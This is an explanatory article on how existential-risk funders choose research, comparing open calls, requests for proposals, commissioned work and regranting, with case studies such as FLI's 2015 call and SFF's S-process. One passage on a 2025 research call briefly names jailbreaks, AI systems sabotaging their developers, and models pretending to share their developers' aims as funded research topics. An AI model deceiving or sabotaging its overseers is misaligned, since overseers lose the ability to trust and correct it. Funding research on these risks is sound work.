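# How funders allocate grants for existential-risk research: open calls and commissioned work

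## What ways do funders have of choosing existential-risk research?

Existential-risk research studies threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, and ways to reduce them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 call for applications quotes a public statement by AI researchers and company heads that places extinction from AI alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Most of the field works on those three threats. Hardly anyone can sell the results, because preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people not yet born. Governments pay for some of the work, and a few philanthropists pay for much of the rest.

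The number of AI safety funders has grown. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recall in *Closing the LTFF* that few others made grants in the field when the fund began in 2017, whereas the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, profiles thirteen funders. The money is still concentrated. Manifund estimates from public information that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, about seven times as much as the next largest funder and more than ten times as much as any other for which it has a figure. Jack Lewars argues in Funding Anthropalypse's *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that concentration should be judged by whether anyone could take over as a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew, and that often nobody could. Lewars runs a donor advisory and acknowledges the conflict of interest, but Manifund's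 figures are consistent with his account.

### The main funders

- Coefficient Giving, the largest, went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put its giving across all causes at over $1 billion in 2025.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, chiefly with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025. Moskovitz joined as a second funder for the main round of 2026, which came to $63.13 million.
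- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small, early grants, often to individuals. EA Funds, the organisation that housed it, counts more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, when the LTFF's managers closed it and EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds of its own, among them one for nuclear weapons policy. It directed over $75 million in 2025. It is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, as Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* confirms.
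- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, lists eight grants for 2025 worth $7.08 million. Apart from a programme for people who make media about AI safety, it accepts no unsolicited requests.

### Two questions, four modes

These funders choose research in four ways, depending on who sets the research question and who decides which people are considered. Either the researcher or the funder can set the question, and either people can put themselves forward or the funder can pick them.

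| | Anyone eligible may apply | The funder picks whom to consider |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher sets the question | Open application | Invited support for the researcher's own agenda |
| The funder sets the question | Request for proposals (RFP) | Commissioned work |

There are two kinds of open call. In an open application, the applicant chooses a question within the funder's broad mission. In a request for proposals (RFP), the funder publishes the topics it wants people to work on and waits for bids. In commissioned work, the funder both sets the question and picks who does the work. A staff-led grant is one that the funder's staff find or initiate without an open call, whoever thought of the question.

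Grantmakers often use a different pair of terms, passive and active. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, draws on two and a half years at Coefficient Giving to define passive grantmaking as evaluating the proposals that arrive, and active grantmaking as generating new projects and finding people for them. He counts designing an RFP as active, although anyone may answer one, so "active" does not mean "closed". Hazell adds that passive grantmakers do far more than accept or reject proposals. They may ask for a budget that expands one strand of work and shrinks another, change the length of the grant, or suggest a hire. These changes can somewhat alter the question an applicant proposed to study, even in an open call.

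A single funder can run several modes at once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes applications through its main grant rounds, while its *Initiative Committee* takes none and acts on "internally-developed initiatives". Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, according to Manifund, but it also has open requests for proposals (RFPs) for training programmes and events. Some calls fall between the modes. SFF's themed rounds of 2026 named a cause, such as climate change, and left nearly everything else to the applicant. Through Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, Coefficient Giving lists initiatives it would like to see and asks founders to come forward, much like an RFP for whole organisations.

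Funders give most of the money outside open applications. Six of the thirteen funders Manifund lists take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, some 8 percent of the roughly $1.85 billion expected from all thirteen. This comparison is crude because some money is counted twice, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, and one of its teams accepts general applications. Correcting for these problems would not close the gap.

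### One study by four routes

A hypothetical project shows what each way of choosing research requires of a funder. Suppose smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun for several years after a nuclear war, and harvests failed. An agronomist could work out how much food a region could still grow, store and move.

With an open application, the researcher proposes her own study. The funder needs a mission broad enough to include it and someone who can judge a crop model, but it doesn't need a prior view about food. EA Funds argues that this approach "finds projects nobody thought to ask for". Her study can still fall outside a fund's scope. EA Funds' own Transformative AI Fund is always open, but it currently supports nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI, because its managers see fewer opportunities in nuclear work and have limited expertise in it. SFF would consider her if she had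 a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money for her.

Her chances there would be modest. Of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, whose work is related to the study. Evaluators on only one of the round's three tracks recommended any of that money.

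With an RFP, the funder has to decide beforehand that food after nuclear war deserves money ahead of other topics. It also has to describe the topic well enough for strangers to bid on it, for example by specifying whether to model crops, fisheries or trade, and whether to assume two years of darkness or ten. The funder does not have to know that the agronomist exists. Because she and her rivals will be answering the same question, their bids will be easier to compare than proposals for a crop model and for monitoring pathogens. Longview, which has a nuclear fund and occasionally issues RFPs, might issue such a call, though it had none open on any subject at the start of November 2026.

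A funder that commissions a study must know both what it wants to find out and who can find it out. For example, it might ask one team how many people Australia could feed in the third year after a war. It also needs a rough idea of what the work should cost, since it will have no competing bids to help it spot a padded budget. Commissioning offers little protection against a poor question, because a team that has just been offered money has little incentive to say the question is poor.

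With invited support, the funder offers money to a researcher it knows, directly or through someone else, and lets the researcher choose the subject. For example, a staff member who has read the agronomist's earlier papers and trusts her judgement offers her two years of salary, and she decides the time is best spent studying food after nuclear war. The funder may know almost nothing about that subject. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme that opened in September 2026, similarly funds people rather than set projects, but it is closer to an open application because it accepts applications and nominations from anyone.

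### Regranting

A funder can also let others choose whom to fund through regranting, which gives outside individuals or organisations a budget from which they recommend or make grants. This requires the funder to know good regranters who in turn know good researchers. A regranter might, for example, have met an agronomist at a conference that no programme officer attended.

SFF delegates in two layers. About forty people, whom it calls Speculators, each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, or about $20 million in total. They approve quick grants, which guarantee the applicant a place in the next main round. SFF reports that over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, so Speculators largely decide which applications to the open call are evaluated. The figure doesn't show what share of all applicants got through.

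Within the round, a second group evaluates the applications, and in 2025 it had twelve members, called Recommenders. Each specified a curve for every application, showing how the value of additional money changed as the amount grew, and revised the curves in discussion. Tallinn specified similar curves for the value of deferring to each Recommender. Software used all these curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money. Tallinn could adjust the amounts at the end, though other people had largely made the choices by then.

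Funders can combine regranting with any of the four modes. A Speculator, for example, works from applications. A regranter who thinks food supply is neglected could commission the agronomist's study, and another who admires her work could fund whatever she does next.

### Grants and contracts

The mode determines how a project comes to a funder's attention, and the terms of payment are separate. The EA Forum's *Grantmaking* entry defines grantmaking as giving "non-repayable funds or products for a particular purpose or project". A grantee has to make an honest effort towards that purpose and usually has to submit a report. If the agronomist's model proves useless for reasons she could not foresee, she has still spent the grant properly.

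Under a contract with deliverables, the funder buys a specified output, such as a dataset of crop yields due by June, and may withhold payment if the output is late or falls short. Contracts suit commissioned work when the funder can describe the finished product in advance, which is why they suit exploratory research badly. A funder can also commission work through a grant, setting the question and choosing the team but leaving the rest to them.

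Many arrangements lie somewhere between. Hazell mentions grants whose second half depends on reaching certain milestones, which makes them more like contracts. At the looser end, SFF typically lists the purpose of its 2025 recommendations as "general support" of an organisation or a line of research. Prizes pay for work already done. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, paid out $75,000 in prizes between July and September 2026. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed, but a researcher without savings needs other income while doing the work.

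### The funding bar and counterfactual impact

Whether a funder uses open calls or commissions work, it needs a rule for when to stop making grants. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. If a project costs C, and the funder expects the world to be worth V with the grant and V₀ without it, then the grant's counterfactual impact is the difference, V − V₀. The grant meets a funding bar of b if (V − V₀)/C is at least b.

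The difficulty lies in V₀. Suppose the food study yields 3 units of benefit per dollar and the bar is 2. If there is an even chance that another funder would have paid for the whole study, half the expected benefit would have come about anyway, so the grant adds only 1.5 units per dollar and the study misses the bar. But the grant would also free that funder to spend its money on something else. If that yields 2 units per dollar, the grant's expected effect is half of 3 plus half of 2, or 2.5, and the study clears the bar. To make this calculation, a funder needs a view of what its peers are likely to do. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions the "counterfactual likelihood of funding" among the things donors would otherwise have to investigate for themselves.

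Funders need to include different things in V₀ for open calls and commissioned work. An agronomist who applies to an open call has probably sent the same application to several funders, so the main unknown is whether another would fund it. A commissioned study would rarely have happened without the funder, but its team would have been doing other work, and the funder should subtract the value of that work.

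The bar is also a less exact filter than the formula implies. Funding Anthropalypse quotes Coefficient Giving as saying that it can typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". Projects well above the largest donor's bar evidently still lack money, partly for reasons unrelated to merit. Hazell writes that funders' firm preferences sometimes rule out grants that their staff would like to make. He also writes that at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar fail or wait because too few people were available to evaluate them.

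The choice of mode could affect speed, coverage, choice of grantees and quality. Speed is how long a researcher waits between having an idea and receiving the money. Coverage is which risks and topics, such as food after nuclear war, receive any work at all. Choice of grantees includes whether a researcher whom no funder has met stands a chance against one they all know. Quality is whether the resulting study is correct and useful. Only the Future Fund, in 2022, has published a direct comparison of modes it had run side by side.

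## How does a request for proposals work?

In a request for proposals, the funder's staff or advisers first choose topics, describe what they want on each, decide roughly how much to spend and advertise the call. Researchers usually answer with a short outline, often called an expression of interest (EOI), and the funder invites those with the better outlines to write a full proposal. A panel of outside experts or the funder's own staff then pick the winners, settle the budgets and arrange payment. Two examples are the calls for AI safety research run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015 and by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in 2025.

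### The Future of Life Institute's call of 2015

In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research because so many leading AI researchers signed the letter. FLI opened its call for proposals on January 22. It was the first formal RFP in the field, according to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy.

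The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) defines its subject broadly. Its example topics include mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified, liability law, autonomous weapons, labour market forecasts and summer schools for graduate students. Other projects were also eligible if they aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. The institute expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education, but the final split would depend on the applications.

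FLI set aside about $6 million of Musk's gift for the call. Applicants could request roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years for a research project, and up to $1.5 million for a new AI policy centre. FLI wanted research too speculative or too long-term for conventional funders. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and vice versa.

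Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, carried a notice of the call, so researchers with no connection to AI safety could come across it. Applicants had less than six weeks to respond. The initial proposal for a research project was a summary of 300 to 500 words with a draft budget and a CV. FLI did not require earlier publications on the topic, because it hoped to draw people into areas new to them.

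About 300 teams applied, requesting a total of about $100 million. Tegmark (2015), FLI's president, wrote in *AI grant results* that expert reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff, who were reading the applications while considering adding money, found fewer very strong ones than they had expected from FLI's poll of its reviewers. GiveWell attributed the difference to FLI being both a partner in judging the proposals and a fundraiser seeking money for them from Open Philanthropy.

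A full proposal could be up to 15 pages long and needed a detailed budget, three referees and a list of the team's other funding. On the advice of reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although its own range for project grants started at about that amount. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew at this stage, and the final list had relatively few projects on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. GiveWell suspected that the pressure to request less money had contributed to both, but its staff never asked the teams why they withdrew.

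Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them by expected impact per dollar. The breadth of the call made ranking hard because the panel had to compare proposals as different as a study of AI's economic effects and a method for making robots explain their decisions. Ranked proposals are funded in order until the money runs out, so Open Philanthropy's contribution of $1.186 million paid for projects further down the list.

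The budgets then had to be adjusted because Musk's donation had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, and every one-year project would have left money unspent in the later years. Howie Lempel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, helped to spread the budgets of shorter projects over more time, and Open Philanthropy's contribution covered some of the rest. FLI also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs, at 15 percent. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities.

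On July 1, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced grants totaling about $7 million for 37 projects. About one applicant in eight received a grant. The largest was about $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a small forecasting project. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected it to cover most of the cost of a part-time researcher for a year. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives September 1 as the payment date, a little over seven months after the call opened. The money came through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity that pays out grants on the adviser's recommendation. Grantees with three-year projects received a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for them to plan hires.

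### Open Philanthropy's review of 2017

Open Philanthropy published an assessment a year and a half into the projects. *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) covers the results and Open Philanthropy's part in the selection.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 initial proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would probably not have advanced without him. Ten advanced, of which the panel eventually funded four and rejected four. The other two were either withdrawn or also rejected. Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that his presence had helped.

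The same figures give some indication of how well a 500-word outline works as a filter. About 75 of the 300 applications became full proposals, and FLI funded 37 of them, or roughly half. Four of the ten that Amodei had saved from rejection were funded, so reviewers had apparently been about to discard proposals not much worse than those they kept. But ten cases are too few to be sure, and the panel may have been more receptive to Amodei's picks because he was advising a prospective donor.

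About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is the review's closest measure of what the extra money achieved, but it would be more informative if Open Philanthropy had given the same figures for the other 29 projects. It is also unclear how many of the eight received grants because of the extra money. In 2015, GiveWell thought it very unlikely that the call would have funded them otherwise. By 2017, Open Philanthropy thought it plausible that FLI would have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller.

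Open Philanthropy was pleased with only some of the grants. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, singled out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the call. It would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, and Open Philanthropy thought they were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway. It expected two grants for rationality training to be valuable, and had since funded both recipients itself.

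Many projects cost surprisingly little, running for three years on about $60,000 a year, which is less than a single graduate student might be expected to cost. Part of the reason may be that FLI designed the call to give smaller grants on average so that it could fund more projects, which worried some applicants at the time.

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. Academics write papers and attend workshops with or without a particular grant, so these totals show that the grantees were active but not how much of the activity the grants caused. Open Philanthropy used them only as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety. It thought its own contribution to these effects was probably small, because the call would have gone ahead without its money.

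Open Philanthropy also looked for effects on larger funders. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who led one of the winning projects, had argued for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. An NSF official had approached him partly because of FLI's open letter, but Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the RFP had also played a part. It suspected a connection with a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence. If either connection was real, the $7 million call influenced spending by funders with much larger budgets, an effect that a count of papers would not capture.

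Lempel concluded that Open Philanthropy's contribution had been worth the money, but he was less confident that it had been worth the substantial time he put in.

All of these judgments come from a co-funder, Open Philanthropy, which held many of them with low confidence because it had not evaluated the projects in depth. Dewey had helped FLI run the call before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Lempel had worked on the budgets, so both were assessing a project they had contributed to. FLI's staff read the review before publication. The review also has no comparison group, such as teams that narrowly missed a grant or researchers whom a funder had picked without a call and given a similar sum. Six good projects out of eight is encouraging, but it can't show whether an RFP was a better use of $1.186 million than approaching the same number of researchers directly.

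### Relabelling existing work

After the review, Open Philanthropy was more worried that some proposals address AI safety in name while the researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway. Researchers have a strong temptation to relabel their work, because moving to a new subject takes time and effort. An RFP makes relabelling easy, because applicants can take the wording from its published list of topics. Suppose a computer scientist already works on proving that software has no errors. She can describe her next paper as a step towards verified AI, and she may well believe it. The funder gets a competent paper, but research in the field is almost the same as it would have been without the grant. In terms of the funding bar, V and V₀ are nearly equal, however good the paper is.

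Open Philanthropy did not say how many of the 37 projects had this problem, and it avoided naming projects to protect reputations.

FLI had some protection against applicants relabelling old work as new. Full proposals had to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's present research and list all current and pending grants, which could help a reviewer spot relabelled work. But a close fit with someone's existing research is also evidence that they can do the project well, and FLI scored applicants on their qualifications for the topic. FLI also made relabelling easier by accepting any project on robust or beneficial AI. A funder can write narrower rules if it knows the subject well enough to define what counts as new.

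### Open Philanthropy's call of 2025

By 2025 Open Philanthropy knew AI safety well enough to make a specific request. *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed 21 technical research areas, which concerned how AI systems behave and how to build and test them. In a companion guide, Open Philanthropy linked to hundreds of papers, suggested about a hundred projects and explained what it was looking for in each area.

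The section on jailbreaks shows how narrow these rules could be. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers tried to prevent. Many researchers already studied how to make models answer questions they should refuse, but Open Philanthropy required proposals to focus on cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not cases in which it merely misunderstands or makes something up. A researcher working on an ordinary jailbreaking paper would have had to change the experiment to qualify. For control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system were trying to sabotage its developers, applicants had to provide a set of realistic tasks, a team to design the safeguards and a team to attack them.

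Staff drew up the list with the help of technical advisers. Writing one section of such a call usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outsiders, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a training placement with the team. The result still depends on who works there. Open Philanthropy warned that the areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant as a list of the most important ones. For example, in a comment under Jake Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a fellow grantmaker wrote that without Mendel, who had joined about a year earlier, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because the commenter knew those areas much less well.

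Open Philanthropy also marked its staff's preferences, with a star beside their eight favourite areas and a dagger beside three where it would set a high bar. It advised applicants who had a choice to avoid those three. Six of the starred areas dealt with either attacking and strengthening models' safeguards or sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims. The areas with daggers were conceptual work on AI risk, entirely new approaches to making superhuman AI safe, and new kinds of model that people could understand more easily.

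Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about these topics, and it pointed them to a section on its motives before the list of areas. The stars helped these newcomers see which areas were more likely to be funded, but they were easy to misread. An area might have a star because it mattered most, or partly because the staff knew how to judge it, and an outsider couldn't tell which. A philosopher interested in AI risk would have learned mainly that the odds were poor. Outside the competition, another commenter on Mendel's post uses the guide to help people entering the field think about which experiments they could run or learn to run.

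Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing costs to a new organisation. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest by April 15, 2025, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. If it was interested, it asked for research plans, a timeline and a budget. Staff made the decisions, without an outside panel. For a small grant, the written material and a short video call would usually be enough, while a larger one needed further discussion.

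Staff evaluated applications as they arrived, so they could not rank them all against each other as FLI's panel had done. Instead, they judged each one against a funding bar and could spend more if many cleared it. They could also send an EOI back for improvement. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals: Technical AI Safety Research*, a later version of the call, kept the form open until July 15 for people who had been told to "revise and resubmit" their EOIs. Late entries from anyone else faced a high bar and slow replies, as most staff had moved on to other stages of the project.

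Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. It appears never to have published its findings, and neither the number of applicants nor a list of the awards is public. According to Mendel, the technical AI safety team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, but that total includes grants made outside the call, and the team tripled its headcount over the same period. A few winners are known from other sources. For example, Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, reproduces a September 2025 university notice about two awards to the computer scientist Huan Sun. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have announced a second technical round, although MATS mentions future RFPs. The funder has said that it will probably follow up its AI governance call, which closed in January 2026.

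Other funders do release such numbers. For the first round of its Alignment Project, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported more than 800 applications, 101 invitations to submit full proposals and 60 grants. It invited about one applicant in eight, compared with FLI's one in four, but funded a slightly larger share of those it invited than FLI did. In each case, around 40 teams wrote a full proposal and received no grant, although the British call drew more than twice as many applicants. The drawback of a stricter first screening is that more depends on it, and the proposals Amodei rescued suggest that reviewers of short outlines turn away some good research.

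### Calls in 2026

A funder can also change its plans after people have applied. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals: AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning* closed on February 7, 2026. Eighteen days later, the funder announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It continued to evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

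Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, which was expanding at the time, invited expressions of interest of up to 500 words, due by May 11, 2026, for work on preventing engineered biological threats and on responding to them if prevention fails. Its concerns included mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, and AI systems that make biological weapons easier to develop. Anyone could apply, including people working in industry or alone. The team urged people to apply even with half-formed ideas, because it had noticed that those with exciting proposals were often slow to ask for money.

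When it issued the call, the team expected to grant more than $100 million that year. It had passed $150 million by about September, up from $65 million in all of 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Those figures cover all its biosecurity grants, including any that staff found themselves, and Coefficient Giving does not say how much of the increase came through the call.

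## How do open applications work?

Applicants to an open call choose their own questions, so their proposals have little in common. A funder may have to decide whether $40,000 is better spent on a crop model or on a salary for someone to study AI governance. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a handful of managers judged applications against a shared bar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses software to combine its evaluators' separate judgements and does not need them to agree.

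### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) relied on people with other jobs to recommend grants. By its own account, five volunteers made the recommendations in December 2020. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explains in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with such work to form deep views about it.

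A commenter on an EA Funds update had the impression that one manager investigated each application from start to finish. This would save time on small requests, but the result would depend heavily on who picked up the application, so the other managers' votes matter as a check. For its spring 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) used "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". Independent votes keep the first person to speak from swaying the rest, and discussion gives managers who know the subject a chance to change minds. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the fund's host, then ran its own checks on the managers' recommendations.

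The Long-Term Future Fund's bar for grants depended on how much money it had, so a proposal rejected in one half-year could be accepted in another. After applications closed in 2019, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and its managers reopened the round for two weeks. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a later appeal to donors, uses invented but representative projects to show what the fund might support at different levels of income.

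In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund described real applications that had fallen just above or below its bar for funding, for amounts from $6,000 to $175,000. One applicant wanted a $40,000 stipend to spend eight months studying how coalitions form in AI governance, using company data and game theory. The applicant had produced more than 50 interviews on emerging technology, led research teams and expanded student groups from 20 members to over 200. Another applicant wanted a stipend to finish a book whose earlier sections had been funded by others. Neither application sounds weak, but a record like the first applicant's shows only that the person can finish a study, not how much the study will change what others do. Fund managers can easily misjudge that effect by a factor of two, which is enough to decide a case near the bar.

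The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also changed how it handled deadlines. It ran rounds in 2019 and later took applications at any time, for amounts from $1,000 to $500,000 and occasionally more, according to EA Funds. In early 2025 it tried rounds again, with a deadline of February 15, replies by March 31 and most payments by April 30. It hoped to adjust its funding bar as the supply of money changed, and to give applicants predictable reply dates. Rounds also reduce the need for managers to guess what applications will arrive later. But when a reader of LTFF's *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025) asked on deadline day about the next round, Parikh could say only that it would probably be in the following quarter. When the fund closed in August 2026, he again described it as a place where people could apply at any time without an introduction.

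The Long-Term Future Fund's grants have averaged about $43,000 over its lifetime. Its latest available acceptance rate is 19.3 percent for 2023, when it reportedly granted $6.67 million. Both 2023 figures come from Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*, a machine-generated reference page. They may be unreliable, because the same page puts the fund's lifetime giving at $20 million, while EA Funds puts it at nearly $35 million.

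One of Parikh's reasons for closing the fund was that it could be only so open. He was often most excited by grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, but these took disproportionate time and created legal and reputational risks for CEA. He found himself choosing what to consider based on what CEA could handle. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff. It typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Parikh thinks LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, so the new fund cannot simply inherit it. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not yet evaluated the new team.

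### Proposals that nobody can judge

Funders that accept a wider range of projects more often receive proposals that none of their evaluators understands. ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funds almost any kind of project, from asteroid hunting to software that screens the customers of DNA manufacturers. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander reported 654 applications and 42 grants, about one in sixteen. He wrote that many of the rejected ideas were great, and that he sometimes turned one down because his team couldn't evaluate it in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting it. He rejected others because of conflicts of interest, a shortage of money or a poor fit with his approach. He did not say how many he rejected for each reason.

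About 100 people offered to evaluate or advise, but Alexander never called on them because no proposal clearly matched their expertise, so more volunteers would not necessarily have helped. A programme this broad needs different specialists every year, and its organisers can't tell which ones until the applications arrive.

Suppose the agronomist from the earlier example applied for a grant to work on her crop model. A generalist could check her budget and call her referees, but without a crop scientist to ask, could not tell whether her assumptions about yields in dim light were sound. The generalist would be tempted to refuse, because a failed grant is publicly embarrassing and nobody notices when a good study never takes place. A funder that issues a request for proposals has less of this problem, because it can find reviewers for its topic before anyone applies.

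### The S-process

SFF's S-process (short for "simulation process") can fund a project even if only one evaluator sees the point of it. Each evaluator, called a Recommender, draws a curve m(x) for an application, showing the value of one more dollar to an applicant who already has x dollars. The value of a grant of size X is the area under the curve from 0 to X. Curves usually slope downwards, since the first $50,000 may pay for the lead researcher and the last $50,000 for a conference.

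The software then simulates the Recommenders taking turns, with each directing some money to the applicants that their own curves rank highest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The Recommenders look at the result, vote on which applications to discuss, revise their curves and run the simulation again, repeating this until the last meeting ends. The funder's own curves, which rate the Recommenders, affect how much money each Recommender directs.

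Suppose two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 to divide, and the funder trusts them equally. For simplicity, they take turns giving out $50,000 at a time. The table shows the value per dollar each Recommender assigns to each successive $50,000 an applicant receives.

| Applicant and request | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food study, $100,000 | 10, 8 | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |
| Pathogen monitoring, $150,000 | 7, 6, 5 | 8, 7, 6 | 7.5, 6.5, 5.5 |
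| AI testing, $150,000 | 7, 6, 5 | 10, 9, 6 | 8.5, 7.5, 5.5 |

Ana gives the food study its first block, which she values at 10. Ben gives AI testing its first block, which he also values at 10. Ana then gives the food study a second block, which she values at 8, and Ben gives AI testing a second, which he values at 9. The food study is now fully funded, so Ana gives a block to pathogen monitoring, which she values at 7. Ben adds another block there, also valued at 7, because a third block for AI testing is worth only 6 to him. Each applicant ends up with $100,000.

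If the funder had instead averaged the two sets of scores and funded the six blocks with the highest averages, pathogen monitoring and AI testing would have received $150,000 each. The food study would have received nothing, because its best block averages 5 and the weakest funded block would have averaged 5.5.

Whether turn-taking is an improvement depends on what Ben meant by zero. If he knows about crops and thinks the study is worthless, averaging is better by the two Recommenders' own numbers, because the blocks it funds have averages that add up to 41, compared with 39 under turn-taking. But if he wrote zero because he knows nothing about crops, the average treats his ignorance as evidence against the study. Without his zeros, the study's averages become 10 and 8, which would also give each applicant $100,000. Turn-taking thus protects a project from evaluators who don't understand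 it. The agronomist still needs a Recommender who values the study, as Ana does, and SFF requires Recommenders only to skim each eligible application.

The same rule can also let one person's mistake through. SFF's safeguards are the discussions, the funder's final adjustments and Recommenders' right to publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025 they disowned two: $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology and $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, to which at least two Recommenders objected. The funder can also ignore the process. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round ended, and the round's eventual recommendation was $223,000.

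### The 2025 round

SFF divided its twelve Recommenders for 2025 into three tracks. The Fairness Track focused on ways to spread the benefits of AI and power over it, the Freedom Track on ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Main Track covered everything. Applicants could flag a proposal for one of the specialised tracks, but Recommenders in every track could evaluate all eligible applications. SFF also added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which used the average of the Recommenders' curves and so directed a share of the money to broadly popular projects.

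| Track | Recommenders | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean | none | no estimate given | $3.58 million |

The labels had little effect on where the money went. The Freedom Track's three Recommenders directed nearly $14 million, but applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million. More than half of the total went to applications with neither flag. SFF does not explain why the Freedom Track directed so much more than planned. Tallinn may have deferred more to its Recommenders, or they may have seen more worth funding.

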